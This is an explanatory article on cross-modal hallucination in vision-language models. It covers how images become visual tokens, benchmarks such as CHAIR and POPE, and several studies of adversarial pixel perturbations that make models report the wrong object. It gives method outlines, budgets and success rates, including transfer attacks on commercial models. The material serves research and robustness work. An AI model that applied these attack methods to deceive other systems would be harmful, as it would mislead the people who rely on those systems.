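# Cross-modal hallucination in multimodal models under adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs

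## How multimodal models read images, and what counts as hallucination

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and documents, and describe scenes to users who cannot see them. Related multimodal models also accept sound or video. All of these models sometimes produce text that the input does not support. For example, a caption may mention a fork that is not in the photograph, or a summary may report speech in a recording of traffic. Researchers usually call this cross-modal hallucination. Grounding is the degree to which an answer depends on the image or sound supplied. In the extreme case, the model describes an image when the user has attached none, an error that researchers call a mirage.

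A model can report a fork that isn't in a photograph for several reasons. Its numerical representation of the photograph may be wrong, or the representation may be right but affect the answer less than the learned association between plates and forks. Telling such cases apart requires some knowledge of how the model works.

### From pixels to words

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, a simple vision-language model built by connecting two existing networks, the image encoder of CLIP (an image-text matching model from OpenAI) and the open language model Vicuna. Much of the research on hallucination uses LLaVA or its successor LLaVA-1.5, partly because anyone can download them and measure what happens inside them.

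A user might show LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of a desk with a laptop, a keyboard and a cup on it, and ask, "Is there a mouse in the image?" According to *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024), the model's visual encoder takes a 336 × 336 pixel version of the photograph and divides it into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. This gives 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in all. Each patch becomes a vector of 1,024 numbers. The encoder's layers then mix information between patches, so the vector for a corner of the keyboard also reflects the laptop beside it.

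The projector then maps the encoder's vectors into the language model's input space. The first LLaVA used a single matrix for this, and LLaVA-1.5 uses a small two-layer network. In one version, described in *X-LLaVA* (2024), the projector turns the 1,024 numbers for each patch into 5,120, the length of the vector for a text token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting vectors, called visual tokens, enter the language model in one sequence with the question's tokens. The language model receives no label such as "laptop" from the encoder. Some other designs compress the image more and lose detail. The Q-Former, a connector used in several 2023 models, typically passes on only 32 tokens per image. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) lists both this loss of detail and the crudeness of simple projectors among the causes of hallucination.

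The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. With $v$ for the visual tokens, $q$ for the question and $a_1, \dots, a_L$ for the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

$$p(a \mid v, q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(a_i \mid v, q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, selects one and appends it to the input for the next step. A wrong word therefore becomes part of the context for all later words. The formula does not require $v$ to affect the probabilities, so a model that produced the same probabilities for every photograph would still satisfy it.

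How much $v$ matters depends partly on attention, the weights by which the model decides how much each earlier token affects the next one. For token $i$, the weight on token $j$ is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})},$$

where the model computes the vectors $q_i$ and $k_j$, each of length $d$, from the two tokens. The weights for one token add up to 1, so the image competes with the text for a fixed total. If a model spread its weights evenly, 576 visual tokens among 24 text tokens would receive 96 percent of the attention, and after 200 more tokens of answer they would receive 72 percent. Real models are far from even. They have many sets of these weights in every layer, and a few tokens with little meaning of their own (attention sinks) often draw a large share.

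### How the parts learn

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. An image encoder and a text encoder turned every image and every caption in the batch into a vector. Training adjusted both encoders so that each image's vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the vector of its own caption, and away from the others. The loss function is the one that van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, named InfoNCE. For a batch of $N$ pairs, with $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$,

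$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}.$$

The fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image $i$ out of all $N$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect that probability. Radford and his co-workers averaged this loss with the corresponding loss for picking the right image for each caption.

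Contrastive training of this kind rewards an encoder only for telling captions apart. The encoder can match "A dog on a sofa" to its image without registering the dog's colour, because the caption differs from most of the other 32,767 captions in many other ways. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, give this as a likely reason why CLIP misses fine detail.

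Liu's team then trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the projection matrix on 595,000 captioned images, so that visual tokens would lead the language model to produce the right caption. The second stage, instruction tuning, taught the model to respond to requests using 158,000 examples: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 reasoning questions. This stage updated both the projection matrix and the language model, but the encoder stayed frozen, so training could not recover details that CLIP had failed to encode.

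A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the 158,000 examples using only captions and lists of objects with their coordinates, not the photographs themselves. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, suspect that such synthetic answers contain details the photographs do not show. If so, instruction tuning presented some hallucinations to the model as correct answers.

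### Kinds of hallucination, and how researchers count them

*Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides hallucinations into three types. In object hallucination, the model describes something that is not in the image, such as a mouse on the desk. In attribute hallucination, it gives a real object a wrong property, such as calling a white cup "red", and in relation hallucination, it misstates the relation between objects, such as saying the cup is "on the laptop". The two most common measures of hallucination cover only object hallucination.

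CHAIR, the older of them, scores captions. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined it in two forms:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

Suppose a caption reads "A woman and her dog sit on a bench beside a bicycle and an umbrella", but the photograph contains no bicycle or umbrella. Two of the five objects named are absent, so the per-object score is 2/5 = 0.4. If three of ten captions name at least one absent object, the per-caption score is 0.3. To decide which objects are present, the procedure uses MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object, and a list of synonyms that maps "player", for instance, to "person". The procedure doesn't count a lighthouse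 that a caption invents, because MSCOCO has no lighthouse category.

In 2018, the captioning systems tested named an absent object in between 7.4 and 17.7 percent of their captions. Five years later, Li and colleagues applied the measure to the first vision-language models built on large language models, and several did worse than their smaller predecessors. The score was also unstable. When Li and colleagues changed the prompt for LLaVA from "Generate a short caption of the image" to "Provide a brief description of the given image", the share of captions with an absent object rose from 32.7 to 62.7 percent, and average length rose from 64 to 91 words. Part of that rise occurred because longer captions have more chances for error. But the share of mentioned objects that were absent also rose, from 10.5 to 18.8 percent, and more chances for error alone would not have changed that share.

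Li and colleagues therefore proposed POPE, which replaces captions with yes-or-no questions. They asked six questions about each of 500 MSCOCO photographs, all of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Three questions are about objects in the photograph, and three are about absent objects chosen in one of three ways: at random, from the most frequent objects in the collection ("popular"), or from the objects that most often appear together with those in the photograph ("adversarial"). For the desk, the present objects are the laptop, keyboard and cup. A random draw might give a giraffe, a surfboard and a train, and the adversarial rule might give a mouse, a book and a chair.

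Suppose a model answers "yes" for the three present objects and also for the mouse. Three of its four "yes" answers are right, so precision is 0.75. It missed no present object, so recall is 1. The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 1 / 1.75 = 0.86. A model that always says "yes" gets precision 0.5, recall 1 and an F1 of 0.67, which overstates its ability. MultiModal-GPT, one of the 2023 models, did this on the popular and adversarial questions. InstructBLIP, the best model in that comparison, answered 88.7 percent of the questions correctly with random objects, 81.4 percent with popular ones and 74.4 percent with adversarial ones.

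Both measures remain in use, though more as a shared basis for comparison than as a difficult test. Current CHAIR evaluations usually follow the protocol in *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025), which uses 500 random MSCOCO photographs and limits each caption to 512 tokens. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses the same limit and a prompt requesting a detailed description. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a version of POPE expanded to 27,000 questions across three image collections. POPE also supplies data for testing hallucination detectors, as in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026), which adds 9,000 similar questions about another photograph collection.

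Some of POPE's labels are wrong. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) checked all 500 photographs by hand and found that 9.3 percent of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8 percent were debatable. For the "no" labels, the figures were 1.7 and 4.3 percent. InternVL2.5-26B had the best average F1 of seventeen models under the original labels but fell to tenth under the corrected ones. POPE also leaves little room to tell models apart, because many already exceed 90 percent on both kinds of question. Some models are now trained on POPE-style questions. For example, *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports fine-tuning on about 160,000 of them before testing on POPE itself.

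*DASH* (2025) introduced a harder successor, DASH-B, which covers 70 kinds of object. Its negative photographs were chosen because several models had wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether the object was present, and people checked that it was absent. This makes DASH-B good for ranking models, but a score on it is a poor guide to how often a model errs on ordinary photographs.

### Three meanings of "adversarial", two kinds of shift

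POPE's use of "adversarial" is easy to confuse with the older one. In most of machine learning an adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, found by optimisation, that is meant to cause an error. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to the image $x$ that makes the model's loss on the correct answer $y$ as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \mathcal{L}(f(x + \delta), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_k| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel value } k.$$

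The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ caps the change to each pixel value, usually as a fraction of the 255 brightness steps. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, a pixel value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, a difference few people would notice. An attacker can also aim for a particular false answer by minimising the loss on that answer instead.

POPE leaves the images unaltered and makes the question difficult by naming an object that would fit the scene. A third usage covers images built to contradict expectation, such as a dog with five legs. In these counterfactual images, unlike perturbed ones, the change is plainly visible and alters the correct answer, and a person who looks carefully will answer correctly.

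Out-of-distribution inputs are of a kind that was rare or absent in training, and they can occur without an adversary. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways test data can differ from training data. Under covariate shift, the images change but the rule from image to label stays the same, as when a cow appears on a beach: $P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x)$ but $P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)$. Under semantic shift, the labels are new, as when a model trained only on cows and horses is shown a tapir. Semantic shift is hard to establish for models trained on much of the web, because nobody can list all the categories in their training data. Most tests of vision-language models therefore use familiar categories in unfamiliar forms or places. The five-legged dog is one such case, since the rule "count the visible legs" still gives the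 correct number.

An early experiment directly linked distribution shift to hallucination. Rohrbach and colleagues tested captioning systems on MSCOCO photographs containing pairs of objects that had never occurred together in the training captions, though each object had occurred separately. The share of captions mentioning an absent object rose from 8.4 to 11.3 percent for TopDown, a leading system, and from 15.4 to 21.3 percent for a simpler one. The exception to this rise was a system whose separate object detector had seen the test photographs during training. Hallucination is still distinct from failure under shift, because a model can hallucinate on an ordinary photograph or fail on an unusual one by missing objects that are there.

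### Entropy and mutual information

Both quantities put a number on how much an image settles a question. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y).$$

If half of all kitchen photographs contain a fork, the answer $Y$ to "Is there a fork?" has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information is the drop in entropy once the evidence $X$ is known, $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$. If the encoder's fork signal is right 90 percent of the time, 0.47 bits of entropy remain, so the signal carries 0.53 bits about the fork. If the signal is right only 60 percent of the time, it carries 0.03 bits. In this example, reducing accuracy by a third removes about 95 percent of the information.

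Pointwise mutual information (PMI) scores a single pairing of image $x$ and description $c$:

$$\text{PMI}(x,c) = \log_2 \frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)}.$$

With the 90 percent signal, the pairing of "fork signal" and "fork" has probability 0.45, compared with 0.25 if the two were independent, so its PMI is 0.85 bits. The mismatched pairing has a PMI of −2.32 bits. Mutual information is the average PMI over all pairings: 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits.

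CLIP is trained with an InfoNCE loss, and Lin and colleagues derive that a perfectly trained InfoNCE model would give image $x$ and caption $c$ the score $\tau \, \text{PMI}(x,c) + b(x)$, with the logarithm to base $e$. The term $b(x)$ is unknown and depends only on the image, so the scores can rank captions for one image but are riskier to compare between images. Van den Oord and colleagues showed that $\log N$ minus the loss is a lower bound on mutual information. This bound can never exceed $\log N$, which is 15 bits for CLIP's batches. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) argues that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. It learns the ratio inside the PMI, up to a factor.

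### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

One explanation for hallucination is **alignment error**, in which the vectors that represent an image do not correctly convey its content to the language model. The fault therefore arises before the language model. ("Alignment" here does not refer to human values.) *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) gives the example of a model describing a red and white sign as a Chinese character. Researchers can test this explanation by replacing the image with a correct written description. If the errors disappear, the language model was able to use the facts but had not received them in usable form from the image.

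Jing and colleagues ran this test on the smaller LLaVA. It answered 85 to 87 percent of POPE's questions correctly with photographs, and its language model scored between 99.7 and 100 percent when given a list of the objects in each photograph instead. This is strong evidence that the language model can use correct information, but the task had become finding a word in a list. On questions about relations between objects, the same model did slightly worse with text than with images (63 against 68 percent).

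Their tests of the other parts support the same conclusion, but less strongly. CLIP alone, choosing between a true and a false statement about a photograph, was right 83 percent of the time with random objects. A simple classifier identified object categories from the larger LLaVA's vectors almost as well after the projector as before it (70.8 versus 72.0 percent on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection), so the projector loses little information. Yet the projected vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.03 to 0.06 with the vectors of matching captions. Jing and colleagues interpret this as poor alignment. The poor alignment may be less serious than it sounds, since LLaVA answers most questions correctly using such vectors.

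A model may hallucinate because its learned priors outweigh the evidence in the image. A learned prior is what training makes a model likely to output before it processes the present input. If priors are to blame, the model should name what is usual, even when someone has edited the image to show the opposite. In an early test, Rohrbach and colleagues trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone, then checked which better predicted each mistake. In the caption "a plate of food with broccoli and a fork", the fork was the mistake. The image model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the word model's top prediction was "fork". Systems that hallucinated more tended to make mistakes that the word model predicted better. Li and colleagues found that roughly half of all objects hallucinated by the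 2023 models came from the ten most frequent of MSCOCO's 80 categories.

Priors and poor encoding can also combine to cause hallucination. Suppose 90 percent of kitchen photographs contain a fork, and a signal that is right 60 percent of the time indicates "no fork". By Bayes' rule, the probability of a fork is still 0.36 / 0.42, or 86 percent, so "yes" is the rational answer when the model is asked whether there is a fork. If the signal is right 99 percent of the time, the probability drops to 8 percent. To blame the prior, an experimenter therefore has to show that the model encoded the visual evidence well and still answered according to the prior.

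A model with **missing commonsense knowledge** identifies everything in the picture but lacks the fact needed to make sense of it. It should then make the same mistake when the scene is described in words, and answer correctly once given the missing fact. If it answers correctly from the description but wrongly from the picture, it has the knowledge, and the error has another cause. Even early models had some commonsense knowledge. When Liu and colleagues showed LLaVA a picture of a man ironing clothes on the back of a vehicle and asked what was unusual, it picked out the ironing.

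One explanation for hallucination is that **attention drifts from the image** as the answer gets longer. It predicts that errors are more common late in long answers and that the weight on the visual tokens is low just before a wrong word. LLaVA's per-object error rate does rise with caption length, although longer captions may also mention smaller and harder objects. A declining share of attention on the image is weak evidence by itself, because that share declines as text accumulates even when every word is correct. A fair comparison is between hallucinated and correct words at the same position in the answer. A better test is to raise the weights on the visual tokens, with everything else unchanged, and measure whether errors decrease.

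## Small image changes that make the encoder report the wrong object

Alignment error is easiest to study when an experimenter causes it on purpose. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) altered the pixels of a photograph of a military tank too slightly for a person to notice. Granite-Vision, a small open vision-language model, described the original as "a military tank" and the altered version as "an ambulance". The researchers computed the change from the visual encoder alone, without running the language model or aiming for any particular wording. The language model then worked as usual, but on visual tokens that resembled those of an ambulance.

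Jing and colleagues had corrected LLaVA's answers to POPE by giving its language model a written list of objects in place of the photograph. An attack on the encoder does the reverse, giving the unchanged language model false information about the image. If the language model uses its input well, its errors should match what the false tokens represent.

### How a small change moves an image's vector

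Write $f(x)$ for the vectors that the encoder produces from image $x$. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a second image $x_t$ and looks for a small change $\delta$ that brings the two sets of vectors together:

$$\min_{\delta} \; D\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x_t)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_k| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel value } k.$$

$D$ is a distance measure, such as the squared difference or one minus the cosine similarity. With an encoder like CLIP, a caption's vector can replace $f(x_t)$, because training put images and captions in the same space. An untargeted attack has no $x_t$ and maximizes the distance between $f(x+\delta)$ and $f(x)$.

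Two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Suppose the caption "a tank" has the vector (1, 0), "an ambulance" has (0, 1), and the photograph has (0.8, 0.6). The photograph's cosine similarity is 0.8 with "a tank" and 0.6 with "an ambulance", so "a tank" is the nearest caption. Turning the photograph's vector by about 12 degrees, to (0.65, 0.75), changes the similarities to 0.65 and 0.76 and makes "an ambulance" the nearest caption.

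Invisible changes can turn a vector that far because there are so many of them. A colour photograph of 336 × 336 pixels contains 338,688 pixel values. Suppose each one affects the gap between the two coordinates with a weight of only 0.0001, positive for some values and negative for others. To move the gap from −0.2 to 0.1, an attacker can raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one, each by about 2.3 brightness steps out of 255. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the gap by about 0.0005. Real encoders are not linear, but over short distances they are close enough to linear that an attacker with access to the encoder can find a good direction in which to change the pixel values.

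Ordinary camera noise rarely makes an encoder mistake a tank for an ambulance, because the encoder is vulnerable to image changes in particular directions. It often acquires this weakness before anyone attaches a language model. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) point out in their survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, that encoders carry weaknesses from their original training into the multimodal model.

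### Replacing one object with another

The tank example was a success selected from many attempts. Zini and his co-workers randomly paired 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 1,000 others, so an attack might have to make a model describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. With a perturbation budget of about 13/255, the description of the altered image matched the target photograph in 41 percent of cases for Granite-Vision, 26 percent for FastVLM, 9 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 2 percent for Phi-3.5-Vision. Doubling the budget raised the rate to 47 percent for Granite-Vision and 21 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but did not change it for Phi-3.5-Vision.

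Phi-3.5's encoder is not especially stable, however. When Zini and colleagues dropped the target and only pushed the vectors away from their original values, the description changed its meaning at least 93 percent of the time on all four models. Phi-3.5 was hard to steer but easy to disturb. One possibility is that the attack matched vectors that only partly determine what Phi's language model receives, since models differ in which encoder layers they use. (A small language model judged all these matches, so differences of a few points mean little.)

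The budget and the choice of vectors both matter in the attack described in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026). Earlier targeted attacks mostly used budgets of 8/255 or 16/255 and had little success at 4/255 or below, which made vision-language models look robust in that range. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar matched the visual tokens after the projector instead of a single summary vector. They moved the token for each part of the altered photograph towards the token for the same part of the target.

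They tested the method on 469 pairs of MSCOCO photographs and asked the model separate questions about each altered image. Full replacement required the model to name the target as the main object, answer "yes" when asked whether the target was there, and answer "no" when asked about the original object. The table gives the percentage of pairs that met this standard and the percentage in which the model at least confirmed the target.

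| Budget | Qwen3-VL, target confirmed | Qwen3-VL, full replacement | Qwen2.5-VL, target confirmed | Qwen2.5-VL, full replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0 | 8.7 | 38.8 | 6.8 |
| 4/255 | 80.6 | 38.2 | 79.5 | 33.0 |
| 8/255 | 98.3 | 64.4 | 96.4 | 66.1 |

At 16/255, the full replacement rate on Qwen3-VL reached 72 percent. Video needed smaller changes. With a budget of 1/255, which lets each pixel value move by one brightness step, the model fully replaced the content of 35.9 percent of 128 short clips and confirmed the target in 70.3 percent. This comparison is loose because the photographs and clips came from different collections.

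A control experiment makes these results good evidence for alignment error. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar also attacked the model's output, adjusting the pixels until the model answered one particular question with the target's name. This attack did slightly better on that question than the attack on the visual tokens, but much worse when the model had to describe the image freely or deny the original object. Its rate of full replacement stayed near 24 percent however large the budget. The attack on the visual tokens used no question, yet the model's answers to several questions agreed with one another and with the target photograph, as one would expect if the false information entered before the language model.

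A third attack, which used a single overall objective to push the encoder's vectors towards a target, never achieved full replacement on photographs. As the perturbation budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255, the rate at which the model denied the original object was present rose from 7.5 to 31 percent, but the model named the target in only about 0.5 percent of cases. A score that only checks for wrong answers therefore doesn't distinguish erasing an object from replacing it with another.

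Many attacks that fell short still had an effect. At 4/255, 42 percent of the altered photographs got Qwen3-VL to confirm the target but failed one of the other checks. The model's descriptions often combined the two images into one plausible scene, which the paper calls semantic fusion. In one case, it described the target's tabby cat lying on the sunlit stone steps of the original dog photograph. In another, the researchers altered a film scene to resemble a clip of someone peeling a potato. The model described a woman outdoors peeling a cylindrical object with a knife, with the film's watermark still in view. When asked separately for the main object or activity, it answered "banana", which was in neither clip.

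These experiments measure how little change is needed under ideal conditions. The researchers had full access to each model and did not test whether the altered images still work after compression or on other models. The method failed to converge on LLaVA-1.5 in the time allowed. A single language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored all the answers, and the researchers did not compare its scores with those of human judges.

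### Disrupting the projector stage

An attacker without access to a model's encoder or projector has to use substitutes. *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) used CLIP as the substitute encoder and trained a linear map as the substitute projector. The map projects onto the directions in which the vectors of images and their captions share the most mutual information. The attack then moved each photograph's projected vector away from its caption's, without aiming at any other object.

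It also weakened the features that distinguish one part of a picture from another. Subtracting the average over all patches from each patch's vector leaves the differences between patches, such as those between a bird and the branch it sits on. A few strong patterns account for much of these differences. Li, Yang and colleagues examined several attacks on four encoders and found that every attack weakened the ten strongest patterns, and that the more effective attacks weakened them more. Their own method is designed to weaken these patterns.

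GPT-4o rated how well each model's captions matched the meaning of human reference captions. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the ratings of seven open models fell by an average of 58.37 percent relative to their original values. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, went from 80.5 to 26.9 out of 100. MiniGPT-4's rating fell by 74 percent, while that of a BLIP-2 version trained specifically on MSCOCO captions fell by only 27 percent. It is less clear how much of this damage occurs at the projector, because the altered photograph passes through the encoder first and the caption ratings reflect both stages together.

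The same study offers the most direct evidence that the language model is not at fault. Li, Yang and colleagues conclude that "the LLM faithfully reasons over flawed tokens". The 3-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL use encoders of the same size, and they scored about equally badly under attack. The stronger language model apparently could not recover information missing from the tokens. In the InternVL3 family, the two versions with a 6-billion-parameter encoder held up much better than those with a 300-million-parameter encoder, although the two also had larger language models.

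The measured damage depends on the type of question. Across the models, accuracy fell from 82.7 to 68.7 percent on yes-or-no questions, from 58.3 to 35.1 percent on counting questions, and from 67.1 to 37.6 percent on other open questions. A model that gets no useful information from the image can still answer yes-or-no questions correctly half the time by guessing, so POPE-style yes-or-no questions would understate the effect of such an attack.

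### Why one altered image can fool many models

None of the seven models used the same encoder as the attack, and the altered photographs affected commercial models as well. The caption ratings fell from 84.5 to 42.1 for GPT-5, from 81.3 to 44.0 for Claude 4.5 and from 85.0 to 39.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Targeted attacks transfer too. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, computed changes on public CLIP encoders and tried the images on ten newer commercial models. At 16/255, 77.1 percent of the attacks succeeded on average. The lowest rate was 62.3 percent, for MiMo V2.5. They tried smaller budgets on six of the models, with these success rates in percent:

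| Model | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52 | 64 | 77.2 |
| Claude 4.6 | 40 | 63 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 53 | 67 | 80.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 57 | 72 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 59 | 71 | 83.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 67 | 79.7 |

An attack counted as successful if a language model rated the caption of the altered image as more than 0.5 similar to a caption of the target, on a scale from 0 to 1. A caption that mixes both scenes could pass, so success did not require full replacement. The attack also reduced the six models' average accuracy on questions about the original photographs from 60.7 to 16.1 percent. (This test used Grok version 4.1.) Extra reasoning did not reliably help. On GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate was 64 percent with reasoning turned off and 70 percent with high reasoning effort.

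Adversarial images transfer between models partly because the models share components. LLaVA-OneVision, Phi-4-Multimodal and MiniCPM-o all start from the same type of SigLIP encoder, though each trains it further. An image that misleads the original encoder has a good chance of misleading each of them.

Encoders with different origins can also arrange images in similar ways. Nie and colleagues measured this with centred kernel alignment (CKA). They passed the same 1,000 photographs through two encoders and collected the vectors in matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per photograph and the average subtracted. The similarity of the two arrangements is

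$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The value is 1 if the arrangements differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. Between a large CLIP encoder and the encoder of InternVL-3.5, the similarity was highest a little before the final layers. Earlier attacks had used only the final layer. One of them, with the same CLIP encoders, succeeded in 36.2 percent of cases on the ten commercial models, compared with 77.1 percent for the new attack, which uses several late layers. The new attack differs in other ways too, so the choice of layers cannot account for the whole gain.

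In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof of why similar geometry matters. They consider two networks that always give the same output for the same image, but the second stores its internal vectors in rotated coordinates. A change to the pixels affects both outputs equally, but a change $\delta$ that does harm when added to the first network's internal vector may affect the second differently. If the first network's output is $w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal vector and $w$ a fixed set of weights, adding $\delta$ changes that output by $w \cdot \delta$. Adding the same $\delta$ to the second network's internal vector changes its output by $w \cdot Q\delta$, where $Q$ is the rotation between the two coordinate systems.

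In the tank example, the harmful change was (−0.15, 0.15). A quarter turn makes it (−0.15, −0.15), which lowers both coordinates equally and leaves "a tank" as the nearest caption. With more dimensions, a random rotation nearly always ruins the attack. In 1,024 dimensions, the length of CLIP's patch vectors in LLaVA-1.5, the effect on the second network would typically be about 2.5 percent of the effect on the first, and as likely to help as to harm. An attacker who uses a public encoder changes pixels but judges progress by that encoder's vectors. The proof suggests that such a change will work on another model to the extent that the two models' vectors have similar geometry, and Gupta and colleagues found this pattern in experiments on vision-language models.

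An attack transfers to another model only if the altered pixels change that model's encoding and that change affects the language model's answer. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared which patches different models weight most heavily. For each pair of models, they took the top fifth of patches in each and divided the number in both sets by the number in either. Two random selections would score about 0.11. SigLIP scored 0.16 with a large CLIP encoder and 0.10 with a smaller one. LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.11 with the large CLIP encoder, although its own encoder is of that type. The patches that stand out in an encoder are therefore a poor guide to the ones the language model uses. These scores come from maps of patch importance, which only roughly indicate what determines an answer.

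Some commercial models have been much harder to fool than the averages suggest. In *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) used the same public encoders and a budget of 16/255, but aimed at a target caption instead of a target image. Their attack succeeded in 67 percent of cases on GPT-4.1, 43 percent on Gemini 3.8 Flash, 41 percent on GPT-5 mini and 35 percent on Gemini 3 Pro, but only 12 percent on GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna may have an encoder that differs more from CLIP, or some other protection, but the company has not published enough detail to tell. The low rate may also be due more to a weak attack than to a robust model. On GPT-5.4, Nie and colleagues' attack succeeded in 77 percent of cases, while the older attack they used for comparison succeeded in 29 percent. They did not test their own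 attack on Luna.

Transfer also becomes less reliable as the allowed pixel change shrinks. On Kimi K2.5, the success rate dropped from about 80 percent at 16/255 to 25 percent at 8/255. The replacements at 4/255 and below all relied on full access to the model, so they don't show how a commercial service would respond to changes that small.

### Invented objects where features are missing

Some attacks try to hide an object instead of replacing it, for instance to keep a face or a document private. Guesmi and Shafique (2026), in *Do Not Leave a Gap*, argue that the usual way of hiding objects causes hallucination. An attack called VIP, for example, suppresses the signals the encoder passes on from the chosen region. In their account, this leaves a gap in the representation, which the language model fills with something plausible. Their alternative makes the region's vectors resemble those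 of the background, so that an object on grass produces tokens like those of the surrounding grass.

The researchers counted invented objects by listing those that appeared only in the altered image's caption and checking each with a separate object detector. The hallucination rate is the number of these objects that the detector could not find, divided by the number of all objects in the caption. For InstructBLIP on ImageNet photographs, both methods hid the object more than 90 percent of the time, but the hallucination rate was 0.43 with suppression and 0.19 with the background method. On MSCOCO photographs, the rates were 0.58 and 0.23. In one example, suppression removed a person from a scene with pigeons and a park bench, and the new caption included a fire hydrant. Plain blurring or masking had similar effects. When the researchers obscured chickens beside a fence, the model's output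 included dogs or cows.

This explanation fits the fork calculation in the previous section, where the learned prior determined the answer because the visual evidence was weak. If it is correct, suppression happens because the encoder passes on too little visual information and the language model fills the gap from its learned prior. In the replacement attacks, by contrast, the false object was already present in the visual tokens.

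The evidence is weaker than the size of the difference suggests. The perturbation budget was 0.2, or 51 brightness steps, which is large enough to be visible, and the three models tested date from 2023. VIP also distorted the photographs far more than the background method did. On a standard scale of visual similarity where 1 means identical, VIP's images for InstructBLIP scored 0.71, while the background method's scored 0.96. The extra hallucinations may therefore result from general damage to the picture rather than from the gap left by the hidden object. In one case, a model's caption for an underwater scene described fireworks, which looks more like general damage because a coral reef gives a model little reason to expect fireworks. The background method also sometimes introduced a new object. In the same scene, it replaced the hidden object with a sea urchin.

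The hallucination rates that Guesmi and Shafique report are also not a reliable measure of how often models invent objects. Their second score is the share of objects from the original caption that remain in the new one. In 23 of the 24 results for attacked images, this score and the hallucination rate add up to exactly 1. The definitions don't require this, since a caption that dropped an object and added nothing would lower the second score without raising the hallucination rate. If the researchers calculated one score from the other, then every omission counts as an invention, including the omission of the object they meant to hide. The examples still show that models sometimes invent objects after suppression.

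### Whether a faithful report of false tokens is hallucination

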